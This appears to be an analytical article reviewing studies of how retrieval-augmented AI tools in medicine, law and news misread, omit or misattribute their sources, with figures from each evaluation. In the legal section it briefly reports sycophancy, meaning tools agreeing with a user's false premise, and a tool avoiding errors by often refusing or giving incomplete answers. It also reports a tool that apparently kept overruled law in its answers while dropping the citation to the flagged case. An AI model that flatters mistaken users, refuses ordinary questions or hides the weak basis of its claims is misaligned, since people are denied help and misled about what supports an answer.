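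For each question, the system retrieved 16 passages from sources that included research abstracts, textbooks, clinical guidelines and Wikipedia. The experts judged 22% of the passages relevant. For 31% of the questions, none of the 16 was relevant. Together the passages supported about a third of the statements a good answer had to contain.

The models then chose poorly from the retrieved passages. GPT-4o used 49% of the relevant passages available, and 41% of the retrieved passages it cited were relevant. The figures for Llama were 27% and 43%. References that were not among the retrieved passages made up 10% of GPT-4o's citations and 38% of Llama's, and the graders could not trace 77% of Llama's outside references.

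Nine medical residents and clinical fellows graded the answers. Without retrieval, 68.0% of GPT-4o's answers were free of factual errors. With retrieval, that share fell by 6.0%, while the share of individual statements that were true fell by only 1.6%, as the arithmetic above would suggest. Llama's share of error-free answers was lower, at 39.5% without retrieval, and fell by 1.0% with it. Both models also gave slightly fewer complete answers with retrieval.

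GPT-4o's statements were true 97.1% of the time when they cited a relevant passage and 95.2% of the time when they cited an irrelevant one, a surprisingly small difference. Its training data presumably included many of these facts. The gap was wider for Llama, at 93.8% and 85.5%. If a checker rejected every statement with an irrelevant citation, most of the statements it rejected would therefore be true.

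Some of the errors the evaluation describes are fabricated analyses. One patient asked for the safest single dose of Advil (ibuprofen). GPT-4o answered 400 mg, probably because several of the retrieved studies had used that amount as a standard single dose. Its use in particular experiments doesn't make it the safest dose for a patient.

In another case, GPT-4o without documents correctly judged a level of 28 ng/mL of the hormone prolactin to be normal. With retrieval, it called the same level abnormal, apparently because a passage gave an upper limit of 25. The normal range differs between groups of people. A claim-by-claim checker would probably pass "the upper limit is 25 ng/mL" and "28 is above the limit". To catch the mistake, it would have to check whether that limit applied to the question.

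Both models date from 2024 and worked from one fixed batch of passages, whereas current assistants can search repeatedly. Simple fixes also helped. When the system filtered out irrelevant passages and used the model's first attempt at an answer as a better search query, Llama's accuracy on one set of exam questions was 12 points higher than without retrieval. GPT-4o improved on only two of five question sets, by 3.4 and 6.6 points.

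### Errors that splitting exposes or hides

Splitting a sentence into separate claims works well when one part is wrong and a passage contradicts that part. *CREDENCE* (2026) gives an example about APOE4, a gene variant associated with Alzheimer's disease. In both versions of a claim, APOE4 increases two chemical changes in nerve cells, but in one it then causes the loss of certain cells and in the other it delays that loss. A checker that took each sentence whole passed both versions, presumably because most of the content matched. After splitting, it rejected the false part. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes the failure that can occur without splitting, in which a checker accepts a statement with several parts on partial evidence.

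The checker misses an omitted exception because it examines only the claims in the answer. If the chatbot states only the permit rule and the size of the shed, both claims are supported and the answer passes. To detect the omission, the checker would have to start from the source and determine what the answer should have included. The medical experts did this with their lists of essential statements, but someone first had to work out those lists from model answers. *Retrieval-augmented systems can be dangerous medical communicators* (2025) argues that literally accurate answers with sources can mislead patients in the same way, by leaving out context.

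Automated checks also have trouble with conclusions drawn from several sources. Suppose one trial shows that a drug lowers blood pressure, and a separate study shows that people with lower blood pressure have fewer strokes. An answer reports both findings and concludes that the drug prevents strokes. That doesn't follow, since the drug might have other effects that cancel the benefit. The first two claims pass, but no single passage states the third. A checker that requires such a passage will reject the conclusion, but it will also reject every sound conclusion that draws on two documents. A checker that accepts combined evidence has to judge whether the conclusion follows from it. Even if the checker rejects the conclusion, an answer with 19 other supported claims still scores 95%, although the conclusion was the part the reader wanted.

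Researchers often publish several papers about one trial, and an answer may cite three of them as three separate confirmations. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) finds that language models acting as medical checkers give such papers too much credit, and notes that existing tests of clinical claims do not cover this. A narrative can also be false as a whole even though each claim in it is correct. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (2025) tests checkers on such narratives, built from summaries of books and television series.

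### Can a model check an inference?

In *When Verification Fails*, Liu, Rao and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can spot a bad inference drawn from correct facts. They suspected that models check only the most prominent part of a claim and accept the rest. Existing benchmarks could not reveal this because their false claims usually contain one obvious error, such as a changed number or a reversed trend.

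The team started with true claims about clinical trial reports, scientific tables and charts. For each claim, a model listed five facts stated directly in the evidence, then relationships between those facts, then conclusions drawn from the relationships. The researchers then had the model corrupt one of the relationships or conclusions, for example by generalising too far, while leaving all five facts intact. Human reviewers removed unclear cases, which left about 200 of these false claims for each type of evidence. The table shows results for four of the eight commercial models tested. "Simple" means a conspicuous error, and "combined" means a bad inference from correct facts.

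| Model | Trial reports: simple errors rejected | Trial reports: combined errors rejected | Charts: simple errors rejected | Charts: combined errors rejected | Charts: true claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 94.1% | 88.7% | 92.5% | 87.7% | 55.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.6% | 86.2% | 94.8% | 83.1% | 52.6% |
| o4-mini | 91.1% | 76.8% | 87.8% | 63.4% | 78.9% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 86.6% | 73.9% | 87.3% | 60.6% | 75.6% |

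All eight models did worse on the combined errors with every type of evidence, although a few drops are no larger than the sampling error of about 3 points. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 look robust on charts partly because they also reject almost half of the true claims, as the last column shows.

Giving the models the relevant facts separately did not consistently help, so finding the facts was not the main difficulty. Explaining how the facts related to one another helped somewhat. When the researchers also supplied the correct conclusions, most models scored almost perfectly on trial reports and tables, where they then only had to detect that the claim differed from the supplied conclusion.

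Gemini 3.0 Flash was also tested with better instructions. When told to accept a claim only if every part had positive support, it rejected more false claims but also more true ones. Telling it to list the parts first made it stricter still. When it was told instead to reject a claim only if something contradicted it, listing the parts made it more lenient. Listing the parts therefore strengthened the effect of whichever rule the model was given, but didn't make it better at telling good inferences from bad. A model was instructed to write the false claims, so the errors that real assistants make may be easier or harder to spot.

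Published accuracy figures for checkers reveal little about this weakness. *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?* (2026) analysed a widely used collection of claim verification tests and found that most items require a model only to locate matching text. Few require it to combine sentences, and almost none require numerical reasoning. A checker can therefore score well on it without having to judge an inference.

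Other work from 2026 tries to check the inference itself. *HiEviDR-Bench* grades the intermediate claims between the sources and the final report, checking each stage in turn. Across 16 models, it found a consistent gap between how good the reports were and how faithfully they combined their evidence. *CompareDR*'s checker may use several sources jointly but is instructed not to "infer missing premises". That rule is right for the stroke example, though Liu, Rao and colleagues' results with Gemini suggest that an instruction alone may not be enough.

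*PRIME* (2026) has agents judge separate conditions, then uses a fixed rule instead of the model to combine those judgments into a conclusion. In one task, the agent reads the eligibility text of a clinical trial and decides whether the trial is restricted to adults, whether it is restricted to one sex and whether it accepts healthy volunteers. One possible conclusion requires the first condition to be true and the other two false. The agent must support its judgments with word-for-word quotations, and the software rejects any that do not match the source. In one version, the same model then rechecks each condition in a fresh session, seeing only the condition and the source text.

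For the shed, the rule would require a permit only if the floor area was more than 10 square metres and the shed stayed for at least 30 days. The resident's shed would stay for three weeks, so the system would correctly tell her that she needs no permit. But a person or model has to write the rule, and one that overlooked the exception in section 4 would leave out the 30-day condition. The system would then wrongly tell her to get a permit, even though every quotation matched the code.

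## Expert grading of legal research tools

Lawyers often have to work out what a rule is before they can apply it. In common-law countries such as the United States, much of the law comes from judges' written decisions, called opinions, and each opinion builds on earlier ones. A legal research tool has to find the relevant opinions and then pick the rule out of pages of surrounding text. In spring 2024, Magesh and colleagues tested how well three commercial tools did this, grading every answer by hand.

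### How a tool can misread a court opinion

An opinion usually recounts the facts, summarises what a lower court decided, sets out each side's arguments and discusses earlier cases. Only the court's ruling on the legal question, called the holding, binds later courts. The rest uses the same formal language, so a search for similar wording can easily return an argument the court rejected.

Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research cited *Robers v. U.S.* (2014) as establishing that a lender who receives the collateral behind a fraudulent loan has got back part of the loan money. The Supreme Court held the opposite. The case concerned a phrase about returning "any part" of the property that fraud victims had lost, and the Court ruled that this refers to the property the banks lost, so the collateral doesn't count. A reader who follows the citation will find a real Supreme Court case about the right phrase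 and the right kind of loan, and will discover the error only by reading the ruling.

Lexis+ AI made a related error when it reported that a new Missouri law makes unauthorised camping on state-owned land a crime. It took its description of the law from the background section of an opinion in which the Missouri Supreme Court struck that law down.

A tool can also attribute a party's position to the court. *Bragg v. Linden Research* (2007) was a dispute over the online game Second Life. Westlaw's tool answered that the court had recognised players' full rights over any digital items they made or held there. The opinion contains a similar statement, but it describes what the defendant had announced: "Linden announced that it would recognize participants' full intellectual property protection." The court took no such position.

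Other errors arise because courts overrule earlier decisions. An overruled opinion stays in the database, and its text doesn't show that it is no longer law. One Lexis+ AI answer stated that when a driver can't produce identification, police may reasonably search the places in the vehicle where the driver may have hidden a wallet. It added that the court in *Arturo D.* had upheld such a search, and cited *People v. Lopez*, the case that overturned *Arturo D.* The sentence about *Arturo D.* is historically true, so a checker that takes one claim at a time might pass it, and the user would be left with a rule that the cited case had abolished.

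A model without a search tool can make this mistake simply because its training data ends before a case is overruled. *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research*, an article in the online law and technology journal LLRX, describes how OpenAI's o3 applied the *Chevron* doctrine in a law school exam. The Supreme Court had overruled *Chevron* in June 2024, a month after the model's training data ended. Lexis+ AI, by contrast, cited the overruling case.

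Whether a decision counts also depends on which court made it. Westlaw's tool correctly reported what a panel of judges on the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, had decided about interest on clients' money. It omitted that a larger group of judges on the same court had later overruled the panel. In another answer, it stated that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed a US Supreme Court decision on federal law, which no state court can do. The Nebraska opinion didn't mention the Supreme Court case.

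AI tools can mishandle exceptions in law, as in the shed example. A federal rule of evidence admits a dying person's statement about the cause of death only in homicide prosecutions and civil cases. Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI answered that lawyers commonly invoke the rule in homicide cases but that it could theoretically apply to any case. Magesh and colleagues suggest that such errors may occur because the model saw far more text about the general rule than about its exception in training, and follows what it learned even when the search has found the exception.

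### The promise of "hallucination-free" citations

Legal publishers launched these tools in late 2023 and early 2024 with strong assurances. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations for Lexis+ AI. Casetext, which Thomson Reuters had bought in 2023, wrote that its CoCounsel assistant did not make up facts. A Thomson Reuters executive said that RAG had cut hallucinations in Westlaw's tool to "nearly zero". In *AI on Trial*, its summary of the study, Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) says the companies offered no hard evidence for such claims and did not define "hallucination" precisely.

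Without a definition of "hallucination," the promises were hard to test. One Thomson Reuters executive seemed to use the word only for invented cases, statutes and regulations, while another applied it to any response that sounds plausible but is completely false. LexisNexis's promise was that its links would lead to real documents. Magesh and colleagues point out that a tool could keep this promise by citing *Brown v. Board of Education*, the Supreme Court's ruling against school segregation, in reply to every question. The misreadings of *Robers*, *Lopez* and *Bragg* would also count as hallucination-free by that standard.

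The researchers also asked Lexis+ AI about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed. It returned a working link to *Luther v. Locke*, a real but obscure decision by a different judge. The search probably matched the word "judge" and the plaintiff's name, William Luther.

Vendors have since softened their language. LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors*, published in May 2026, compared archived web pages with current ones. LexisNexis changed the title of a post to promise "Trustworthy" citations instead of "Hallucination-Free" ones, although the post's web address still contains the old wording. Another publisher, vLex, replaced the heading "Safeguarding against hallucination" with advice to trust but verify. Thomson Reuters now writes of reducing hallucinations and tells users to check everything.

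The author had expected worse. Thomson Reuters advised lawyers to check sources even when it first made its claims, and Harvey, a legal AI start-up, seems never to have promised perfect output. But at least one lawyer quoted LexisNexis's assurance to a court to explain why he had relied on the tool, and later had to pay a $3,500 fine.

### How the 2024 test worked

Magesh and colleagues assembled 202 questions, most of which they wrote or adapted. They registered the questions publicly before the test to avoid suspicion that they had picked ones the tools had failed.

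| Type of question | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| General legal research | 80 | What are the four factors of fair use in copyright? |
| Specific to a place or time | 70 | Can a private party sue under Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act in the Eighth Circuit? |
| False premise | 22 | Which case holds that a pedestrian can steal sunlight from solar panels? |
| Factual recall | 30 | Who wrote the majority opinion in a given case? |

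The team put these questions to Lexis+ AI, Ask Practical Law AI and GPT-4 between 22 March and 22 April 2024. Thomson Reuters refused three requests for access to Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, but granted it after the first results came out. The researchers tested that tool from 23 to 27 May. Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's tool search cases, statutes and regulations, while Ask Practical Law AI searches only articles by Thomson Reuters's lawyer-editors.

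GPT-4, which had no search, served as a baseline. The researchers told it to cite case law and not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary". These instructions made its answers easier to compare with those of the legal tools, but they may also have made responses such as "I don't know" less likely.

Three graders with legal training split the answers among themselves. They marked an answer as hallucinated if it contained any false statement, even a minor one, or if it was correct but misgrounded. They marked it as accurate if it was correct and grounded, and as incomplete if the tool refused to answer or gave correct information without citations. A fourth person, who had only the written instructions, regraded 48 of the answers and chose the same label for 85.4% of them.

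Some of that agreement would occur by luck, so researchers usually report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for it:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means that graders agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means they agree perfectly. Here kappa was 0.77, which implies that the graders would have agreed on about 37% of the answers by chance. That kappa is good for legal grading, though the graders still disagreed on about one answer in seven.

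The team did not use an automated checker because the evidence that an answer is wrong often lies outside the document it cites, for instance in a later case that overruled the cited one. A checker that only compares the answer with the cited text cannot find such an error.

### What the tools got right and wrong

The percentages below are calculated from the paper's answer counts for each task. The paper's text gives Westlaw's accuracy as both 41% and 42%. By the paper's counts, 85 of 202 answers were accurate, which is 42%. The last column shows the share of answers that were hallucinated, excluding incomplete ones.

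| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, without incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 63% | 17% | 46% |
| GPT-4 without search | 49% | 8% | 43% | 47% |

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated equally often, but Lexis+ AI usually gave a full answer and usually got it right. Ask Practical Law AI avoided many errors only because it often failed to give a complete answer, and almost half of the complete answers it did give were wrong. Magesh and colleagues found that responses from Westlaw and Ask Practical Law AI were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's.

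Westlaw's tool also wrote the longest answers, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI. A longer answer has more chances to include a false statement, and one is enough to fail it. If every word carried the same independent risk, Lexis+ AI's rate of 21% would rise to about 31% at Westlaw's length. Westlaw's actual rate was 44%, so length probably explains only part of the gap.

The results for single tasks are based on few questions, and the researchers warn against reading much into them. On 20 questions about well-established legal rules, GPT-4 hallucinated once, Lexis+ AI never and Westlaw's tool nine times, even though Westlaw's tool appears to run on GPT-4. On questions about who wrote an opinion, GPT-4 hallucinated in nine answers out of ten, while Westlaw's tool never did, although nine of its answers were incomplete. Search seems to have prevented guesses about obscure facts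 but added errors on rules that the model may already have known. Similarly, in the medical evaluation, GPT-4o gave fewer error-free answers with retrieved passages than without them.

### Why the answers went wrong

The researchers could see which documents each legal tool had retrieved, but not which passages reached the model. They compared the documents with the answers and judged what had contributed to each hallucination. One hallucination can have several causes, so the columns don't add up to 100%.

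| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Practical Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor retrieval | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Inapplicable authority | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Reasoning error | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Sycophancy | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Poor retrieval often began when a tool failed to identify the legal issue. One question asked whether a court should grant an airline's motion to dismiss a lawsuit over a plane crash. Ask Practical Law AI found articles about motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases because the question contained the phrase "motion to dismiss". The real issue was negligence, which a lawyer would have worked out before searching. Another question required Lexis+ AI to define the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns defendants who were mistaken about the facts. It used a source on "moral turpitude", an unrelated term.

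An inapplicable authority is a real source that doesn't govern the question, because it comes from the wrong court, concerns the wrong statute or is no longer law. For example, Lexis+ AI described a case about tax court deadlines when asked about deadlines under a bankruptcy rule.

The percentages correspond to roughly 40 of Westlaw's 202 answers, 17 of Practical Law's and 10 of Lexis's. Faulty reasoning was the most common cause of errors in Westlaw's answers. Its search often found relevant material, but the model misread it, as in *Bragg*. Better search would therefore have left many of Westlaw's errors in place, much as it did in Leung and colleagues' laboratory pipeline.

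Westlaw's design may have made some errors harder to find. Its database puts a red flag on cases that are no longer good law for at least one point. The researchers noticed that the tool sometimes repeated a proposition from an overruled case without citing the case. They suspect that it wrote the answer first, then added citations but left out any flagged case, which would leave the bad law in the answer without its source. One such statement was about when a court may decide several kinds of claim together. Its source, which a later decision had overruled on that issue, appeared only in the search results below the answer.

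Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a mistaken user, contributed to only about three hallucinated answers across the three tools. The false-premise questions were meant to provoke it, but the tools often corrected the user. One question asked Lexis+ AI for a case showing that negligent government action can violate the right to due process. It replied that negligence cannot violate that right but intentional interference can, and cited cases for both points. Ask Practical Law AI rarely hallucinated on these questions either, mostly because it refused to answer them.

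LLRX nevertheless presents sycophancy as one of six main patterns in legal AI errors and cites this study first. It says that AI often produces plausible arguments for a mistaken premise, nearly the opposite of what the researchers observed. It also cites 2025 research on other tools in which false premises did lead to more errors. Sycophancy may therefore be a problem in legal work, but the Stanford and Yale results are poor evidence for it.

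### What the headline rates leave out

Magesh and colleagues graded groundedness only for correct answers, so the rates of 17% and 33% don't measure how often the tools misread sources. After marking the *Robers* answer incorrect, the grader did not label its citation as real, irrelevant or misread. An answer with a wrong date and no citation would have received the same mark, as would an answer with the year off by one when the question asked for a formatted citation.

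The shares for reasoning errors come closest to isolating fabricated analysis, but they also include simple factual slips and leave out some misused sources, which are counted under inapplicable authority. A few errors are also hard to classify as either misreading or invention. For example, Westlaw's tool quoted a paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules that doesn't exist, and the researchers think it derived the content from a real 1996 court case that the search had found.

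The questions were also harder than typical legal research questions. The team chose topics on which courts disagree or the law had recently changed, because lawyers need research most there and because vendors had claimed to have solved the problem. The study tested that claim and found many counterexamples. It did not estimate how often a lawyer would see an error, which would require a sample of real questions that only the vendors have.

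The researchers also did not test their view that misused sources may be more dangerous than invented cases. The view is plausible, but no lawyer in the study had to find either kind of error. A test would need to give lawyers answers with both kinds of error and record which errors they caught.

### Is the study out of date?

The 2024 figures describe products that have since changed. LexisNexis released a second version of Lexis+ AI soon after the researchers tested the first, and introduced another assistant, Protégé, in January 2025. The LLRX article on marketing claims calls the study outdated and argues that it was already behind the technology when it appeared. It also argues that citing the study against vendors in 2026 is foolish because current tools are much better at avoiding hallucinated legal material.

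The objection is fair as far as the percentages go, since neither 17% nor 33% should be quoted as the error rate of a current product. But the article has no new measurements, so it doesn't show how large the improvement is. Its author thinks it equally foolish to claim that models no longer hallucinate. beSpacific's *“Hallucinations” by West and Lexis AI?* (2026), a legal research blog post, also advises caution with the old results, but notes that in April 2026 a federal appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with CoCounsel.

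LLRX summarises a randomised trial from late 2024 by Schwarcz and colleagues, in which 127 law students completed legal tasks with or without AI. Students who used vLex's Vincent AI, a RAG tool, had about the same hallucination rate as students who used no AI. Those who used OpenAI's o1-preview without retrieval produced better analysis but introduced hallucinations. The students' checking may have affected the results, so the figures can't be compared with those for unchecked answers.

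### The 2025 test against lawyers

In October 2025, Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, published its *VLAIR* report on legal research, which compared four AI products with human lawyers. The products were three specialised legal tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and ChatGPT with web search. Six large law firms helped create 200 questions with reference answers. Lawyers from one US firm answered the same questions within two weeks and could use any research tool except generative AI.

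Vals AI collected the products' answers in July 2025. Lawyers and law librarians then graded all the responses without knowing who or what had written them. At least two people scored each response on three criteria, which Vals AI combined as follows:

Overall score = 0.5 × accuracy + 0.4 × authoritativeness + 0.1 × appropriateness

Authoritativeness measures whether the citations are relevant, valid and strong enough. Appropriateness measures whether the response is clear enough to send to a client.

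The AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. On accuracy alone, the legal products scored 78–81% and ChatGPT scored 80%. The lawyers' accuracy was 71%, according to LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). LLRX's summary of the research compares the products' accuracy with the lawyers' overall score of 69%, which makes the accuracy gap look slightly wider than it was.

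With an average accuracy score of 80%, the share of flawed responses could be anywhere from 20% to 60%, so these figures don't support LLRX's further conclusion that roughly one response in five contains errors. Graders gave each response 0 to 3 points for accuracy. A response with minor errors but the right conclusion received 2 points, and one that was wrong in substance received 0. An average of 80% is 2.4 points, which could mean that 80% of responses received full marks and 20% received 0, or that 40% received full marks and 60% each contained a minor error or omission, though even full marks allowed for small omissions.

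Subtracting these scores from 100 does not give a figure comparable to the 2024 hallucination rates, because a single false statement was enough to fail an answer in 2024, whereas Vals AI gave such an answer partial credit.

The separate scores for accuracy and authoritativeness don't identify responses that misread their sources either. A response that cited the right case but stated the opposite of its holding could receive full marks for authoritativeness and none for accuracy. Readers would need both scores for each answer to count such responses, and the published averages don't provide them.

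Vals AI's lawyer baseline also needs careful interpretation because the lawyers often lost points for short answers, though they had fewer scores of zero than the AI products. They scored 18% on a question about whether the Federal Trade Commission has authority over nonprofit organisations, while the AI products scored 80–100%. The lawyers gave the legal definition and one court ruling but did not explain the exceptions in the reference answer. In practice, a colleague could have asked them for more detail, but the test allowed no follow-up questions.

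Another question asked whether California law lets an investor cancel a sale or claim triple damages "if a sponsor sells through an unlicensed broker". In finance, these words refer to the sale of securities. The lawyers recognised this and scored 100%. The AI products scored between 3% and 80% because they took the question to be about real estate, failed to identify the right provisions, or both. An answer based on property law could cite real provisions, describe them correctly and still be useless to the person who asked.

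The 14 questions that involved several jurisdictions were also difficult. Scores on them averaged 14 points lower than on questions about one jurisdiction, although ChatGPT's score did not fall. One question asked how many states require hospitals to use a standard application form for financial assistance. The reference answer named three and noted that Colorado had repealed its law effective July 2025. None of the legal products found Colorado, and ChatGPT found the two states whose laws were still in force but cited an article instead of the laws. The lawyers scored 55%.

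Vals AI made the search easier by telling the products where to look, with instructions such as "Search California primary law". In one question, it accidentally named the wrong jurisdiction. The lawyers and three of the four products detected the mistake and answered under the correct law. Vals AI excluded the question, but the result fits the earlier finding that legal tools can often correct a false premise.

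The best-known legal products are missing from the results. LawSites reports that Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not opt in, and that vLex withdrew Vincent AI before publication, saying the test was not designed for enterprise tools. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) adds that at least one major vendor took part and then kept its results private. At least one participant is a Vals AI customer, and Vals AI lets vendors withdraw before publication. Vendors with poor scores have an obvious reason to withdraw, so the published results may be better than those of the market as a whole. An earlier Vals AI report from February 2025 did include CoCounsel, but it tested tasks such as summarising documents and answering questions about them, not legal research.

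## Audits of assistants that the public uses

Anyone can test a free chatbot or Google, whereas legal vendors could refuse a test or withdraw from it. Since late 2024, broadcasters, universities and start-ups have put questions to these public assistants and compared the answers with the pages they cite. They check for links that are missing, dead or invented, claims that a working page doesn't support, and answers that leave out context a reader needs. Most of the audits combine at least two of these faults into one figure, so readers can seldom tell from the headline rate how often an assistant misread a real source.

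### News answers graded by journalists

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC ran one of the largest audits, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, published in October 2025. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 questions, such as "Is Türkiye in the EU?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" Each question came with a request to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. The broadcasters collected answers in 14 languages in late May and early June 2025, and their journalists graded 2,709 of them.

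For each criterion, the journalists could find no issues, some issues or significant issues. The table gives the share of answers with significant issues.

| Significant issue | All answers | ChatGPT | Copilot | Gemini | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any kind | 45% | 36% | 37% | 76% | 30% |
| Sourcing | 31% | 24% | 15% | 72% | 15% |
| Missing context | 14% | about 10% | 23% | about 10% | about 10% |

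Accuracy was a significant problem in 20% of all answers, and the four assistants hardly differed, at 18–22%.

The 31% for sourcing covers answers with no links, links to pages that don't exist, and links to real pages that don't contain the claim. The study doesn't give separate rates for the last two, so the figure can't be used as a rate of misread sources. Gemini's figure is high largely because 42% of its answers had no link to a specific page. In 54% of its answers, the journalists also found claims about sources that were wrong or impossible to verify, such as "according to CBC News" above five links to other organisations. The researchers suspect that the request for a particular broadcaster's reporting affected only the wording of Gemini's answers. People who don't make such a request might see this fault less often.

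Assistants sometimes misread the real pages they cite. In an answer to the Lithuanian broadcaster LRT, Gemini wrote that US tariffs on Canada and Mexico applied to "certain goods, including fentanyl-related items". The White House page it cited described the tariffs as a punishment for failing to act against fentanyl trafficking. In an answer to the BBC, ChatGPT wrote that police had reopened a murder investigation after a man's exoneration, but according to the BBC article it cited, the new investigation began while his appeal was under way. The journalist who graded this answer called it "materially unfair to Merseyside Police".

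ChatGPT told the Belgian broadcaster VRT that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024, or about 11%. According to the cited source, researchers had recorded 219 disasters but had enough information to investigate only 29, and climate change had intensified 25 of those, or 86%. The source contains both 25 and 219, so checking only that those numbers appear there would miss the error.

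Perplexity found nothing about an alleged Nazi salute by Elon Musk on 1tv.ge, the website of the Georgian broadcaster GPB. It treated this lack of coverage as a denial, concluding that "according to 1tv.ge, Elon Musk did not use the Nazi salute". Leung and colleagues' pipeline made the same mistake about a company's fundraising.

Some errors came from old pages. Copilot told the BBC that a bird flu vaccine trial "is underway in Oxford" and cited a BBC article from 2006.

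The overall rates depend heavily on which questions were asked. Excluding sourcing problems, 48% of answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" had a significant issue, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. Including sourcing problems, the share of answers with a significant issue ranged from 26% to 67% across broadcasters. That variation may partly reflect how well the assistants handle each language and how strict the journalists were.

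The BBC had run a similar test in December 2024, which allows a rough comparison. The share of answers in the BBC's sample with any significant issue fell from 51% (of 362) to 37% (of 237). Missing context fell from 22% to 13% and accuracy problems from 31% to 25%, though ChatGPT and Perplexity did not improve on accuracy. The first round used paid versions of some assistants and the second used free ones, so the products may have improved more than these figures suggest.

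Newer models have replaced the ones tested in both rounds, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The EBU does not seem to have published a repeat in 2026. According to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), the EBU was still citing the 45% figure at a United Nations event in July.

### News tests from 2026

Other organisations have tested newer assistants, but their grading is less transparent. In May 2026 Forum AI, a start-up that evaluates AI models, released a study of more than 3,100 questions put to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* reports that nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error. Forum AI also says that 90% of the election answers failed, but that figure combines accuracy with political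 bias and choice of sources. Forum AI graded the answers with its own AI model, which it built with help from experts.

Forum AI says the answers with the most impressive citations were also the most likely to contain buried factual errors. If so, readers who treat citations as a sign of quality would be drawn to the less reliable answers. But longer answers tend to have both more citations and more claims that could be false, so length alone might explain the pattern.

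In a later test of eight chatbots, Forum AI found errors in nearly 40% of election answers, according to UA.News' *Nearly 40% of chatbot responses about elections contained errors*, which summarises a Japan Times report. Claude, for instance, described Congressman Don Davis as a former school superintendent because it confused him with someone else.

*Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026), by the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact, tested whether chatbots' answers changed when the same questions were repeated. According to TRT Haber's Turkish news summary of the report, *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, researchers put 22 questions to Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok every day for ten weeks from mid-July, which would come to about 7,700 answers. The chatbots were usually right, but the same question could get a correct answer one day and a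 wrong one the next.

One error clearly came from faulty synthesis. On 4 August, Gemini answered that 12,210 migrants had reached the UK in small boats in the first half of 2026. Full Fact worked out that Gemini had taken the total up to 1 August, 14,526, and subtracted the 2,316 arrivals in July. The subtraction is correct, but the result includes arrivals on 1 August. No source contained the wrong total, and a reader who checked the two original figures would find both accurate.

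### Health answers and their sources

The news audits mostly grade whole answers. SourceCheckup, an automated test for medical answers, compares individual statements with their sources, which makes unsupported claims easier to count. Kevin Wu, Eric Wu and colleagues first described it in a 2024 preprint, which used 1,200 questions and over 40,000 pairs of statements and sources. Their revised study, published in 2025 as *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references*, covered seven models, with 800 questions and about 58,000 pairs.

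Between 50% and 90% of answers, depending on the model, were not fully supported by their sources. Models without web search had to produce references from memory, so a statement could be unsupported because the model had invented the link. This is less likely for GPT-4o with web search, which had real pages to work from, but about 30% of its statements were still unsupported by its sources, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one such statement.

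These two figures suggest that the errors cluster. If each statement had an independent 70% chance of support, an answer with four statements would be fully supported only 24% of the time (0.7⁴). More than half of GPT-4o's answers were fully supported, so unless the answers were very short, the unsupported statements must have been concentrated in some of them. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-4o, but the results show that adding search did not solve the problem in that generation of models.

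### Accurate sentences that may mislead patients

In *Retrieval-augmented systems can be dangerous medical communicators*, a paper for the 2025 machine learning conference ICML, Lionel Wong and colleagues argue that an answer could pass SourceCheckup completely and still give a patient the wrong idea. They tested Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity with 178 searches about 13 disputed diagnoses and 28 medical procedures. They used GPT-4o to label whether the answers mentioned certain facts, and spot-checked its labels.

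In searches for a disputed diagnosis by name, every answer from both products mentioned the dispute. In searches for its symptoms, only 56% of Google's answers and 69% of Perplexity's did. The searches by name are a useful control because they show that both products could find the missing information. Asking about symptoms assumes that the condition exists, and the answers often accepted that assumption.

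The researchers also asked about the complications of medical procedures. Only 4% of Google's answers and 5% of Perplexity's gave statistics on how often the complications occur, and only 6% and 10%, respectively, mentioned the procedure's benefits. Without this information, even an accurate list of complications can make a routine operation look dangerous.

Another test asked both why a procedure is dangerous and why it is safe. The researchers measured the overlap between the two sets of cited pages with the Jaccard similarity:

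J = pages cited in both answers ÷ all different pages cited in either answer

A value of 1 means the two answers cite the same pages, and 0 means they share none. The average was 0.16 for Google and 0.31 for Perplexity. If each answer cited eight pages, these averages would mean about two shared pages for Google and four for Perplexity. When the two answers did cite the same page, they drew on very different parts of it.

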